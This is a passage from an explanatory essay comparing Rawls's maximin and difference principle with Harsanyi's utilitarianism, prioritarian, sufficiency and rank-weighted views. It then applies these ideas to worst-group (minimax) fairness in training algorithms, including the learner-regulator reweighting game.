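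Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Standard decision theory includes a continuity axiom, which implies that someone who prefers a high income to a modest one, and a modest one to slavery, would accept some very small risk of slavery for a chance of the high income. Daskal thinks the natural reply for a Rawlsian is to reject the axiom and hold that no risk to basic liberties is small enough to accept. But he doubts that people often value one thing so much that they would take no risk with it for the sake of something lesser. People who take painkillers for a headache, for instance, seem willing to run a tiny risk to projects that matter far more to them. He thinks rejecting continuity may justify part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties, but does not justify the difference principle.

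Rawls raises another difficulty. If only the worst-off position counts, a penny gained or lost by the worst-off could determine whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars. In his mathematical version, one option pays 0 or n and another pays 1/n or 1. When n is 1,000, the maximin rule selects the option that pays 0.001 or 1 over the option that pays 0 or 1,000. Rawls admits that the rule's choice becomes irrational for some large enough n. He replies that such extreme choices will not arise under just institutions, where higher pay mostly covers training and responsibility, and open competition among growing numbers of educated people keeps the gaps moderate. His defence therefore depends on how economies work, which he considers acceptable.

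Economists often use "maximin" for both the rule of choice and the difference principle, but Rawls distinguished them. The rule is a way for one person to choose when she doesn't know what will happen, while the difference principle is a standard for arranging a society's institutions and would apply even if everyone knew who was going to be poor. Rawls also worried that a shared name would suggest his case rested on an extreme fear of risk. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, therefore set out to defend the principle without using the rule. Daskal notes that Rawls later accepted some of the blame for the confusion.

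### Commitment and reciprocity

The parties are making an agreement, and Rawls thinks a person could rationally take some gambles that she could not honestly agree to. Unlike a gambler, who can try to win back what he loses, a party who agrees to a principle has to live by it permanently, whatever position she turns out to have. She should therefore agree only to principles that she could keep to in the worst position they allow. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment.

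Rawls argues that under the difference principle, the least advantaged can accept that others have more because everyone gains from the arrangement. A utilitarian society might ask them to accept lower prospects for life just because others gain more than they lose. Rawls thinks few people could sustain that much sympathy for others, and that such treatment would damage the self-respect of the least advantaged. These are empirical claims about psychology, and they are most plausible when the sacrifice is large. It is less clear that someone with 13 units would feel much strain over not having 14.

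The better-off could complain of strain too. If a society changes from (13, 60) to (14, 20), they lose 40 units so that others can gain 1. Chung asks why Rawls doesn't count this as the same kind of sacrifice, and finds the answer in his argument from reciprocity:

1. Nobody deserves to be born with greater talents or into a richer family.
2. So the more fortunate have no prior claim to the extra advantages that these can bring.
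3. Everyone's well-being depends on social cooperation, and the more fortunate can expect the others to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms.
4. To maximise an average that gives weight to the gains of the more fortunate would be to favour them twice, since luck has favoured them already.
5. So the more fortunate should gain only in ways that also improve the position of the less fortunate.

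The objection to (13, 60) is that the better-off get their last 40 units at the expense of the people who have least. This argument does not involve risk. Rawls draws a comparison with families, whose members commonly do not want to gain unless the others benefit too.

The weakest step is the claim about favouring the fortunate twice. If nobody deserves her talents, the more fortunate have no special claim to the 40 units, but it doesn't follow that the units count for nothing. Parfit's warning about arguments from luck applies here too. Rawls offers reciprocity to explain why both classes could find the principle acceptable, not strictly as an argument for it, because in his theory the arguments have to come from the original position. Reciprocity explains why the better-off might settle for (14, 20), but not why it would be unreasonable for them to ask for something in between.

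### Three axioms that lead to leximin

Economists have reached leximin, which compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off and so on, without imagining a contract. They consider rankings of all possible distributions of benefit and require three things of them:

- **Anonymity:** It makes no difference who holds which position, so (1, 10) and (10, 1) are equally good.
- **Pareto:** A distribution that Pareto-dominates another is better.
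- **Hammond equity:** Suppose one person is worse off than another under both of two distributions, the two people's interests conflict, and the choice makes no difference to anyone else. Then the distribution that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good as the other. The economist Peter Hammond proposed this condition in 1976.

Leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies all three. The reasoning is short when there are two people. Take (3, 4) and (1, 10):

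1. The first person is worse off than the second under both (2, 4) and (1, 10), and she does better under (2, 4). By Hammond equity, (2, 4) is at least as good as (1, 10).
2. By Pareto, (3, 4) is better than (2, 4).
3. So (3, 4) is better than (1, 10).
4. By anonymity, (10, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 10), so (3, 4) is better than (10, 1) too.

The comparison is simpler when the worst-off person has the same amount in both distributions, as in (3, 4) and (5, 3). Anonymity lets us reorder (5, 3) as (3, 5), which is better than (3, 4) by the Pareto principle.

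The proof is sound, but it assumes most of what a critic of leximin would dispute when it assumes Hammond equity. That axiom favors the worse-off person however little she gains and however much the other person loses, so it ranks (1.02, 1.03) at least as high as (1, 1,000,000). A utilitarian can accept anonymity and Pareto but will insist on comparing the gain with the loss.

In return, Hammond equity needs much less information. We have to know who is worse off and which distribution is better for each person, but not by how much. Rawls claims a similar advantage for the difference principle, since once we have identified the least advantaged position, we need only ask which institutions make it best. He also states a leximin version of his principle, but doubts that anyone will need it, because he thinks that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to help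 the worst-off as well.

### What the difference principle covers

Rawls limits the principle to the basic structure of society, meaning how major institutions such as the constitution, the property system and the economy fit together to assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. He focuses on these institutions because they affect people profoundly and from birth. This limit matters when applying the principle to a single policy, because Rawls considers it a mistake to demand that every transaction be just when viewed in isolation. Free trade, for example, may hurt the workers in one industry and still be justified because it is better for the least advantaged.

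Rawls contrasts this with allocative justice, which concerns how to divide a given stock of goods among particular people with known needs. If those people did not produce the goods and have no prior claims on them, he thinks it natural to share the goods by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. He doesn't propose the difference principle for such cases.

The difference principle ranks below two others. Equal basic liberties come first, so a society may not take away some people's votes to raise incomes, even those of the poorest. Fair equality of opportunity comes next, and requires that people of similar ability and motivation have similar prospects whatever family they were born into. The difference principle then determines which inequalities of income, wealth and authority may remain.

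Rawls measures advantage by primary goods instead of happiness. Primary goods include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. This makes it easier to compare people, but those with more primary goods do not always have better lives. Chung models an economy in which people respond to incentives, and finds that when their productive abilities differ enough, utilitarian institutions give everyone more overall well-being than Rawls's principles do. This is possible only because Rawls's principles do not aim directly at the well-being of the worst-off.

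Rawls treats the least advantaged roughly as an economic class. He suggests counting everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median, and admits that any line is somewhat arbitrary. He also assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range, which lets him set health care aside.

### Whether the argument applies to a single algorithm

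Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems can be part of what Rawls calls the basic structure of society. He points out that major institutions already consist of people and technology working together. These institutions now use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, welfare, housing, loans and insurance. He finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of justice to such systems.

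One ground Gabriel gives is what Rawls calls background justice. Many separate choices, each acceptable in itself, can add up to inequalities so large that some people have to take whatever terms the rich and powerful offer them. Institutions have to counteract this, and Gabriel thinks algorithms increasingly affect whether they do. He cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's example of credit scoring, in which a lender labels someone a risk and charges her more, which makes her more likely to default. Gabriel's other ground is that some of these systems profoundly affect people's lives, for example by helping to determine whether they can get housing or how much health care they receive.

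When a system shapes the basic structure, Gabriel thinks we should ask whether it does as much for the least advantaged as any alternative design could. A system that left them worse off in absolute terms would fail this test, however efficient it was. He doesn't think it is enough to let companies build what they like and then redistribute the proceeds, partly because money cannot make up for every loss of self-respect. He is less certain about search engines and recommender systems, which influence what people believe and want but may have little to do with background justice.

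How far this reasoning extends depends on what belongs to the basic structure, and Rawls's statements about that are not fully consistent. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, describes a dispute between scholars who include only legally coercive institutions and those who include any institution with profound effects on people's lives. A court's risk score would count on either view, but a private bank's credit model would count only on the second. Westerstrand applies Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. That seems to cover a company whose software recommends films, which is hard to reconcile with Rawls's reasons for singling out the basic structure.

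Even if Gabriel is right, designers should not necessarily minimise the largest group error, because an error rate is not a primary good. If a bank correctly predicts that a woman would not repay a loan and refuses her, the model's loss is 0, but she still goes without the money. A model could have a very low error rate for poor applicants because it correctly refuses nearly all of them. To apply the difference principle, the bank would have to ask how its lending affects poor people's income and opportunities, and whether another policy, such as smaller loans, would help them more.

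The group with the highest error is also not necessarily Rawls's least advantaged class. Suppose a credit model makes the most mistakes about applicants under 30, many of whom earn good salaries. Its designer could reduce their error by letting the model wrongly refuse more applicants who are older and poorer. The highest group error would fall, but the people with the lowest incomes would be worse off.

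Rawls allows sex and race to define relevant positions when a society uses them to assign basic rights unequally. Inequalities that favoured men would then have to benefit women and be acceptable from their standpoint. A bail algorithm that wrongly kept one race in jail more often might be close to such a case. But Gabriel treats some forms of algorithmic discrimination as violations of equal basic liberties, which take priority over the difference principle. Rawls's theory may therefore support equal treatment more than minimax in bail decisions.

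Rawls's reasons for looking at the worst outcome are also weaker here. The designer of an algorithm can usually estimate each group's error rate and knows how large the groups are, so probabilities are available. An applicant refused by one bank can often try another, and she has made no lifelong commitment. A missed cancer is far more serious, but Rawls set health care aside, and dividing a fixed number of treatments among known patients looks like allocative justice. The economic forces that Rawls relied on also don't rule out extreme trade-offs in software, such as nearly doubling group A's error in the scan example to lower group C's by a tenth of a point.

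The axioms for leximin do not depend on the basic structure, but they concern individuals, so they support worst-group objectives less directly than they might seem to. Anonymity becomes much more controversial when designers apply it to groups of different sizes. Suppose an algorithm makes errors on 10 per cent of a group of 900 people and 30 per cent of a group of 100, for a total of 120 wrong decisions. If the two groups swapped error rates, the total would be 280. Under anonymity between groups, the two results would be equally good, even though 160 more people would get a wrong decision in the second.

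## The case for counting everyone's gains: average utility, priority and minimum floors

Utilitarians object that maximin ignores every gain that does not improve the worst-off position. In papers from 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with the device Rawls later used, a choice behind a veil of ignorance. He thought people choosing this way would want the highest average utility.

### Equal chances of being anyone

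Harsanyi begins with the difference between a personal preference and a moral judgement. A wealthy man who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is only saying what suits him. He would be making a moral judgement if he compared the two systems as though he didn't know his position in either. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Someone who makes a moral judgement about a society of n people chooses as if she had the same chance, 1/n, of being each of them.
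2. If she turned out to be a particular person, she would have that person's tastes as well as circumstances, and so that person's utility, u.
3. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability.
4. Her expected utility is therefore u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n, which is the society's average utility.
5. So she prefers the society with the higher average.

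If two classes of equal size could have utilities of either (14, 20) or (13, 60), someone maximizing average utility would compare the averages, 17 and 36.5, and choose (13, 60).

Rawls rejects the assumption of equal chances because the parties have no evidence for it. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if he loses. If you bet on a win, you are treating a win as at least as likely as a loss. By the same reasoning, someone who follows the maximin rule acts as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no reason for her to think so. Arrow (1973), however, in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, treats it as unresolved whether probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty.

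Harsanyi also gives a better reply in a footnote, where he says the equal chances can express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. The chooser then needs no evidence for the 1/n probabilities, because they aren't estimates. But this makes the first step of his argument a moral premise, and Rawls could answer that we can give people equal concern without adding up their gains and losses.

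Rawls also doubts the second step. A person normally compares possible outcomes by her own values, but Harsanyi's chooser has none, since she might become a monk or a banker, with that person's aims. Rawls therefore doubts that her expected utility means anything. Harsanyi answers that we compare other people's satisfactions all the time, for example when we decide which friend would enjoy a present more. He thinks the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, so comparing your utility with mine means asking how I would feel with your biology and your past. This makes the comparison meaningful, though it is often hard to carry out.

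Harsanyi and Rawls also disagree about how to measure utility. Harsanyi infers it from the risks people take. If a woman pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, he concludes that $1,000 matters to her at least 1,000 times as much as $5. Rawls objects that such figures reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that the figures show how badly she wants the money.

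If we measure utility in this way, it already includes people's dislike of risk, and maximising the average can strongly favour the poor. Rawls concedes this. He suggests that reasonable people behind the veil might dislike risk so much that maximising average utility and following the difference principle would lead to almost the same economic policies. The difference principle would then be preferable because it is simpler.

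The philosopher Michael Moehler thinks that neither side wins. His article, whose abstract appears in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on the Rawls-Harsanyi Dispute* (2018), argues that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different conclusions mainly because they built different moral ideals into their models, more than because they disagreed about how to apply decision theory to the original position. Harsanyi's best defence of equal chances is a moral one, which supports Moehler's view. If Moehler is right, we can use the veil to work out what follows from a moral ideal but not to choose the ideal, so looking at what each principle recommends in particular cases becomes more important.

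### Small gains at great cost

Harsanyi first attacks maximin as a rule for one person's choices. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, which requires flying there the next day. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin she must stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that nobody who followed the rule could cross a street.

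Rawls defended the rule only for the original position, so Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle directly, with cases in which the worst-off person gains little and somebody else loses a lot:

- A doctor has enough of an antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer.
- A society has resources left over after meeting everyone's material needs. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give a person with a severe learning disability training that might at most teach him to tie his shoelaces.
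- An extremely expensive treatment would improve one severely disabled person's condition very slightly, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education.

Harsanyi says that the difference principle favours the cancer patient, the training and the treatment, and that all three choices go against both utilitarianism and common sense.

Harsanyi's antibiotic case is weaker than he thought. Suppose the healthy patient would live another 40 years with the drug and the cancer patient another six months, and either would die at once without it. Measured in remaining years, the choice is between (40, 0) and (0, 0.5). The minimum is 0 either way, so maximin ranks the options equally, and leximin ranks giving the drug to the healthy patient higher. Harsanyi gets his result only by counting the cancer patient as worse off whoever receives the drug. The education cases don't have this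 problem, because the disabled person is worse off whatever the society does.

Rawls accepts that his principle gives this kind of priority to the worst-off, and defends it with Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never only as means. On this view, denying someone help because others would benefit more treats him as a means. Harsanyi finds this argument forced, because nobody is using the disabled person's body, abilities or property, and he had no prior right to the money. If refusing someone a small benefit did treat him as a means, refusing the mathematician a large one would do so even more clearly. Arrow raises a similar doubt, since the difference principle requires the talented to use their talents for the less able.

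In 1974 Rawls replied that maximin is a principle for large-scale institutions and was never meant to govern how doctors treat patients or universities treat students. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that the examples have nothing to do with scale. A country also has to decide whether its health budget should favour the patients who would benefit most or those most hopelessly ill, and that choice can affect several hundred thousand people. He asks at what number of people one moral principle would give way to another.

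Harsanyi's question about numbers partly misses Rawls's point, because the difference principle applies to a certain kind of institution, not to every decision that affects enough people. But Harsanyi's national examples still need an answer. Rawls could reply that he measures advantage by primary goods and sets serious illness aside. That would limit the objection, but the principle would then give no guidance in many of the cases where people most want it.

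Rawls does mean his theory to cover saving for future generations. Arrow argues that maximin would most likely require no saving, because the first generation loses by any saving and later generations will be richer anyway if technology keeps improving. Rawls avoids this result by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, although elsewhere he assumes that they take no interest in one another. Harsanyi calls the assumption about descendants ad hoc. Utilitarians have the opposite problem, because simple versions of their theory can require a country to save more than half its income. Harsanyi thinks such calculations exaggerate how much later generations would gain from extra wealth.

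### How often the two rules disagree

Rawls's other defence is that just institutions will not produce such extreme trade-offs. Arrow discusses this as close-knittedness, the assumption that whenever the better-off gain, the worst-off gain too. He considers this plainly false, because a government can cut income tax for the rich and welfare payments for the poor at the same time. Even with perfectly equal opportunity, luck and inheritance would produce inequalities, and people's interests would conflict.

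Arrow adds that if everyone's satisfaction rose and fell together, as the assumption implies, maximising the total would lead to the same policies as maximin, so there would be no practical reason to prefer Rawls's principle.

Taxation shows how an economy can be close-knit only at some tax rates. Suppose a government taxes the most productive workers and gives the money to the least productive. As the rate rises, the most productive work less, and above some rate, further increases reduce revenue and hurt both groups. Below that rate, their interests conflict. A maximin government would raise the tax to that rate, while a utilitarian government would normally stop sooner because it also counts the taxpayers' losses.

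Arrow concludes that the two principles would not differ much in practice, and that maximin would have unacceptable consequences if they did. He imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to provide them. Harsanyi agrees that maximin would have unacceptable consequences if the principles differed, but thinks they already differ in some important cases.

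Harsanyi concedes that maximin is often a useful approximation. Setting a tax by maximin takes much less information than setting it by average utility, which requires knowing how much an extra dollar is worth to people at every income. If a maximin study recommends a top tax rate of 50 per cent, Harsanyi says, a utilitarian can infer that the right rate is no higher and probably only a little lower. But he insists that maximin's convenience does not make it a basic moral principle, which has to be exactly right.

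### Extra weight for the worse-off

Many people find both principles too extreme. They would not sacrifice a brilliant student's education for a trivial benefit to someone worse off, but they would accept a smaller total if it helped the people who have least. Parfit discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent of two must choose where to live. One child is healthy and happy, and the other has a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would greatly benefit the healthy child, while moving to the city would give the disabled child a smaller benefit from special treatment. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, but that other considerations could outweigh that urgency.

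Nagel calls a decision to move to the city for the sake of a disabled child egalitarian. Parfit suspects that Nagel is really moved by the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, helping the child would be just as urgent if he were an only child, with no inequality to reduce. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because others are lower down. Similarly, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of her own absolute level, whether or not anyone else is doing better. On the priority view, there is therefore nothing good about levelling down.

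The priority view goes further than the usual utilitarian argument for redistribution. Utilitarians often want to transfer money to the poor because an extra £100 usually improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's, but they favour giving it to the rich person if he would benefit more. Prioritarians give extra weight to the poor person's benefit even when the two benefits are equal. Like maximin, the priority view can favour a smaller benefit for someone worse off, but it also holds that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it.

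Parfit leaves the amount of priority to judgement. A formula associated with the economist Anthony Atkinson expresses it as a number, e, the inequality-aversion parameter:

W = sum of u^(1−e) ÷ (1−e) over everyone, or the sum of the logarithms of u when e = 1.

In this formula, u is a person's benefit, which must be positive, and the best option is the one with the highest W. A small increase in u raises W by u^(−e) per unit. When e is 0, every unit adds the same amount, so W is the total benefit. When e is 2, a unit for someone at 40 counts 6.25 times as much as a unit for someone at 100, since (100 ÷ 40)² = 6.25.

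One policy would leave three people with benefits of (100, 100, 40), and another would leave them with (60, 60, 45). The first has the higher total, 240 against 165, and the second has the higher minimum. To make W easier to read, the table converts it into an equal-level equivalent. This is the benefit that would be as good as the policy if all three people had it. For (100, 100, 40) at e = 2, it is 66.7.

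| e | Weight of a unit at 40 compared with one at 100 | Equivalent of (100, 100, 40) | Equivalent of (60, 60, 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total) | 1 | 80.0 | 55.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 39 | 55.4 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 98 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Infinity (maximin) | no limit | 40.0 | 45.0 |

The ranking changes at about e = 4.8. At e = 4, a unit for the person at 40 counts 39 times as much as a unit for someone at 100, and the formula still favours (100, 100, 40). Someone can therefore care a great deal about the worst-off and still disagree with maximin. Maximin lies at the far end of the scale, where no number of units for the better-off could make up for one unit lost by the worst-off.

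This is because the worst-off person's share of W grows as e increases. In (100, 100, 40), the term for the person at 40 is 56 per cent of the sum at e = 2 and 95 per cent at e = 5, and it approaches 100 per cent as e increases further. Arrow shows in general that an equivalent formula approaches the minimum as its parameter approaches infinity. He interprets the parameter as the risk aversion of someone who has an equal chance of being anyone. Maximin is therefore a limiting case of Harsanyi's average utilitarianism, in which the chooser is infinitely averse to risk.

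The number of people affected also matters at any finite e. If the first policy left 1,000 people at 100 for every one at 40, and the second left those 1,000 at 60 and the one at 45, the second would not rank higher until e was between 18 and 19. Maximin would choose the second policy even if a billion people had to drop from 100 to 60 to raise one person from 40 to 45.

The formula has a weakness that the total and maximin don't have. It compares benefits as ratios, so the result depends on where the scale starts. For example, the ranking of (100, 100, 40) and (60, 60, 45) flips between e = 4 and e = 5. Adding 100 to every benefit leaves the differences between the outcomes unchanged, but the ranking then flips between e = 13 and e = 14. A value of e therefore means little until we say what u measures and what counts as zero. If u is income, even a utilitarian may want e to be above 0, because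 money is worth less to people who have more of it. If u is well-being, any e above 0 expresses moral priority for the worse off.

The priority view also has trouble with risk. Suppose only one person is affected, and she can have either a benefit of 69 for certain or equal chances of 100 and 40. The gamble's expected benefit is 70, so it is slightly better for her. But if we weight the outcomes with e = 1, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain 63, so we would choose the 69 for her. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that priority has no place here, because nobody else's claims compete with hers. McCarthy argues in *The Priority View* that any general definition of the view has to involve risk. He defends the idea that benefits matter more to the worse off, but concludes that the priority view fails.

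### Making sure that people have enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters is whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. According to a review of his later book, *On Inequality*, "enough" means enough to lead a life one could reasonably find satisfying, which is much more than bare survival.

In Frankfurt's best-known example, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four units, everyone dies, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. If we count only survival, maximin ranks these outcomes equally because the worst-off person dies in both, while the sufficiency principle favours saving eight.

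Sufficiency shares maximin's concern for people at the bottom, but gives their claims no special weight once they have enough. It also needs a rule for comparing policies that leave some people below the threshold. One option is to count the people who fall short, and another is to add up their shortfalls. If 50 is enough, one person falls short under both (100, 100, 40) and (60, 60, 45), so counting people gives a tie, while adding up shortfalls favours (60, 60, 45), where the total is 5 rather than 10. If 70 is enough, counting people favours (100, 100, 40), because two people have enough under it and nobody does under (60, 60, 45). Counting people can also direct help to those just below the threshold, who are the easiest to lift over it, while those far below get nothing. A defender of sufficiency can avoid this by giving more weight to people further down, but that brings back a form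 of priority.

A floor constraint guarantees everyone a minimum and maximises the average above it. As under maximin, the interests of people below the floor can't be traded away for gains to others, but the worst-off get no special priority once they reach it. Rawls expected many people to find such a mixed principle more reasonable than his own, and experiments on impartial choice have since found considerable support for it.

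Rawls asks how anyone would choose the floor. In the example, a floor of 40 or less selects (100, 100, 40), a floor above 40 and up to 45 selects (60, 60, 45), and neither policy meets a higher one. If someone always sets the floor as high as any available policy can meet, she will make the same choices as the difference principle would, even if she says she rejects it. Rawls claims only that we don't yet know what her view is, not that this proves she holds his. He raises the same objection to a rule that maximises the average minus some fraction of the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's benefits are), since someone has to choose the fraction.

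The complaint is fair, but it applies to any view between total utility and maximin, including the priority view, which leaves e unspecified. A floor can also be as extreme as maximin when someone falls just below it. With a floor of 41, the first policy misses by one unit, and society has to give up 75 units of total benefit to comply. Defending the floor on independent grounds, such as what people need to live decently, answers both problems better than picking a round number.

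### Weight by rank

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) seeks a middle position by changing how the parties choose. She accepts Harsanyi's equal chances and his assumption that people can compare utilities, but rejects his claim that a rational person must maximise expected utility. In her view, a person must also decide how much weight to give worse outcomes compared with better ones, and reasonable people can differ about this.

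Her example is a policy that would leave 20 per cent of people with a utility of 1, 50 per cent with 4, 29 per cent with 6 and 1 per cent with 7. The alternative gives everyone 4. She builds up the unequal policy in layers. Everyone gets at least 1, 80 per cent get another 3, 30 per cent get a further 2, and 1 per cent get 1 more on top. A utilitarian multiplies each layer by the share of people who receive it:

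1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01.

The unequal policy narrowly wins. Someone more cautious might square the shares, so that layers which reach fewer people count for proportionately less:

1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.10.

Now the equal policy is better. Maximin gives the upper layers no weight, and values the unequal policy at 1.

To decide how cautious the parties should be, Buchak considers how we choose for other people. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but she thinks you should use ice on his unless you know that he would take the risk. She concludes that when we choose for someone whose attitude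 to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. If everyone behind the veil does the same, they will agree on what she calls relative prioritarianism, a principle that gives more weight to people who rank lower in society.

Like maximin, this view has special concern for those at the bottom, but it also considers everyone else. Buchak argues that society owes a justification to anyone who could have done better under another policy, and a stronger one to the worse-off. The better-off may still have a reasonable complaint if they lose 2,000 units so that others can gain 10.

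On Buchak's view, how much a benefit matters depends on the recipient's rank, while on Parfit's it depends on her absolute level. If everyone else became much poorer, a benefit to someone at 60 would matter less on Buchak's view, because she would have moved up the ranking. On Parfit's view it would matter as much as before. Using rank has the advantage that it doesn't matter where the scale starts. The policy (100, 100, 40) gives everyone 40 and two-thirds of people another 60, while (60, 60, 45) gives everyone 45 and two-thirds another 15. The second policy is better only if the weight on the extra benefit to the two-thirds is below one-ninth, and this remains true if we add 100 to every benefit.

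Buchak doesn't say exactly how cautious a reasonable person can be, so her view doesn't settle this example by itself. To choose (60, 60, 45), a person behind the veil would have to give up a two-in-three chance of 40 more units to avoid a one-in-three chance of 5 fewer. Few people would say that a reasonable person choosing on a stranger's behalf could accept no more risk than that.

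## How algorithms are trained to protect the worst-off group

The principles discussed so far have counterparts in software, because training a model means choosing a quantity to minimise. Ordinary training is utilitarian because it minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies 5 per cent of the examples has 5 per cent of the weight. Worst-group training instead minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error.

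In *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro proposed this objective for classification, the task of sorting cases into categories. They treat each group's error as a separate goal and consider only Pareto-optimal models, which they describe as doing no unnecessary harm because lowering one group's error would raise another's. From these, they choose the model whose largest group error is smallest.

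Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and enough flexibility, one model can be best for every group in two cases. In the first, people with the same features have the same chances of each outcome whatever their group. In the second, the features reveal almost perfectly who belongs to which group, so the model can in effect treat each group separately. Trade-offs arise between these extremes, for example when a lender's model doesn't use age and younger and older applicants with the same income and debts repay at different rates.

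### Minimax compared with equal error

The proof that a minimax model is never worse for any group than a model with equal errors is short:

1. Suppose some available model has the same error, e, for every group. Its largest group error is then e.
2. No available model has a smaller largest group error than the minimax model, so the minimax model's largest group error is at most e.
3. Every other group's error under the minimax model is no higher than the largest one, so it is also at most e.

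If any group's error under the minimax model is below e, the error that every group has under the equal-error model, then the minimax model Pareto-dominates the equal-error model. The proof assumes that the designer chooses both models from the same set and measures their errors on the same people. It also compares minimax only with equal error, and not with ordinary training, which often gives the better-off groups lower error than minimax does.

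Martinez and colleagues conclude that policymakers who insist on equal errors should still start from the minimax model. Policymakers can then raise the model's error for the better-off groups until it matches that of the worst-off group. This is levelling down, but no other way of equalising errors gives any group a lower error.

### The learner and the regulator

Training a separate model for each group would also minimise the largest group error. Diana and colleagues give two reasons for using a single model. Groups can overlap; an older woman, for example, belongs to one group by age and another by sex. And in fields such as credit and insurance, the law may forbid using protected characteristics to make predictions. A single minimax model needs group labels during training but not afterwards. It can also learn about a small group partly from data on people outside it.

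Under standard mathematical conditions, Martinez and colleagues show, every undominated model minimises a weighted sum of group errors for some set of weights. The problem is then to find the right weights. Diana and colleagues do this with a game between two parts of a program, which they call the learner and the regulator:

1. The regulator gives each of the K groups a weight λ, starting with the group's share of the population.
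2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, λ(1)·L(1) + … + λ(K)·L(K).
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η·L(g)), where η is the step size, so groups with higher errors gain weight relative to the rest.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
5. For each new case, the finished system picks one of the T models at random and uses its decision.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the learner's model has errors of 0.10 and 0.30 on them, and the step size is 1. The new weights are 0.8 × e^0.10 = 0.884 and 0.2 × e^0.30 = 0.270. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.77 and 0.23. If the original weights were the groups' population shares, a mistake about someone in the smaller group now counts 1.22 times as much as a mistake about someone in the larger one. After five rounds with the same errors, it would count 2.7 times as much, and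 the weights would be about 0.60 and 0.40. In practice, the learner fits the smaller group better as its weight grows, so the errors change between rounds.

The random choice in step 5 matters because the learner's models can alternate between favouring one group and another. If one model has errors of (0.1, 0.3) and another has (0.3, 0.1), using each half the time gives both groups an average error of 0.2, which may be impossible with any single model. The drawback is that two applicants with identical records can get different decisions.

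To see why the game works, let m be the lowest worst-group error that any available model, or random mixture of models, can achieve.

1. In each round, the learner's weighted error is at most m. It could have chosen the minimax model, and a weighted average of that model's group errors can't exceed the largest of them.
2. The regulator's update rule guarantees that the average weighted error over all the rounds is no more than ε below the average error of the group that did worst overall.
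3. So the worst-off group's average error is at most m + ε.

Diana and colleagues show that this takes T = ln K ÷ (2ε²) rounds when losses lie between 0 and 1. With four groups and ε = 0.05, that is 1.386 ÷ 0.005, or about 278 rounds. Forty groups at the same ε would need 738 rounds, while four groups at ε = 0.01 would need 6,932, so greater precision adds far more rounds than extra groups do. The standard step size for this guarantee is √(8 ln K ÷ T), or about 0.2 in the first example, although the paper prints the formula without the square root.

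The bound assumes the learner finds the best weighted model in every round. It can do so in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. For yes-or-no decisions, there is no efficient way to minimise the share of mistakes exactly, so programs usually minimise a smoother substitute such as log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The guarantee then applies to the substitute, and the share of mistakes may behave differently. Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a "principled heuristic" in such cases.

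Later work has looked for faster methods. The simplest approach is to improve the model only for whichever group is doing worst at the moment, but this can make the model swing back and forth between groups. Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, use information from all the groups at every step, and their method scales better as the number of objectives grows. It searches for an undominated model whose losses are equal once each is multiplied by a weight chosen in advance. With equal weights, no such model exists in the scan example, where the only equal-error version is dominated. Park and colleagues tested the method only on artificial functions. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) also uses artificial data, to test newer general-purpose solvers on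 Diana and colleagues' minimax problem.

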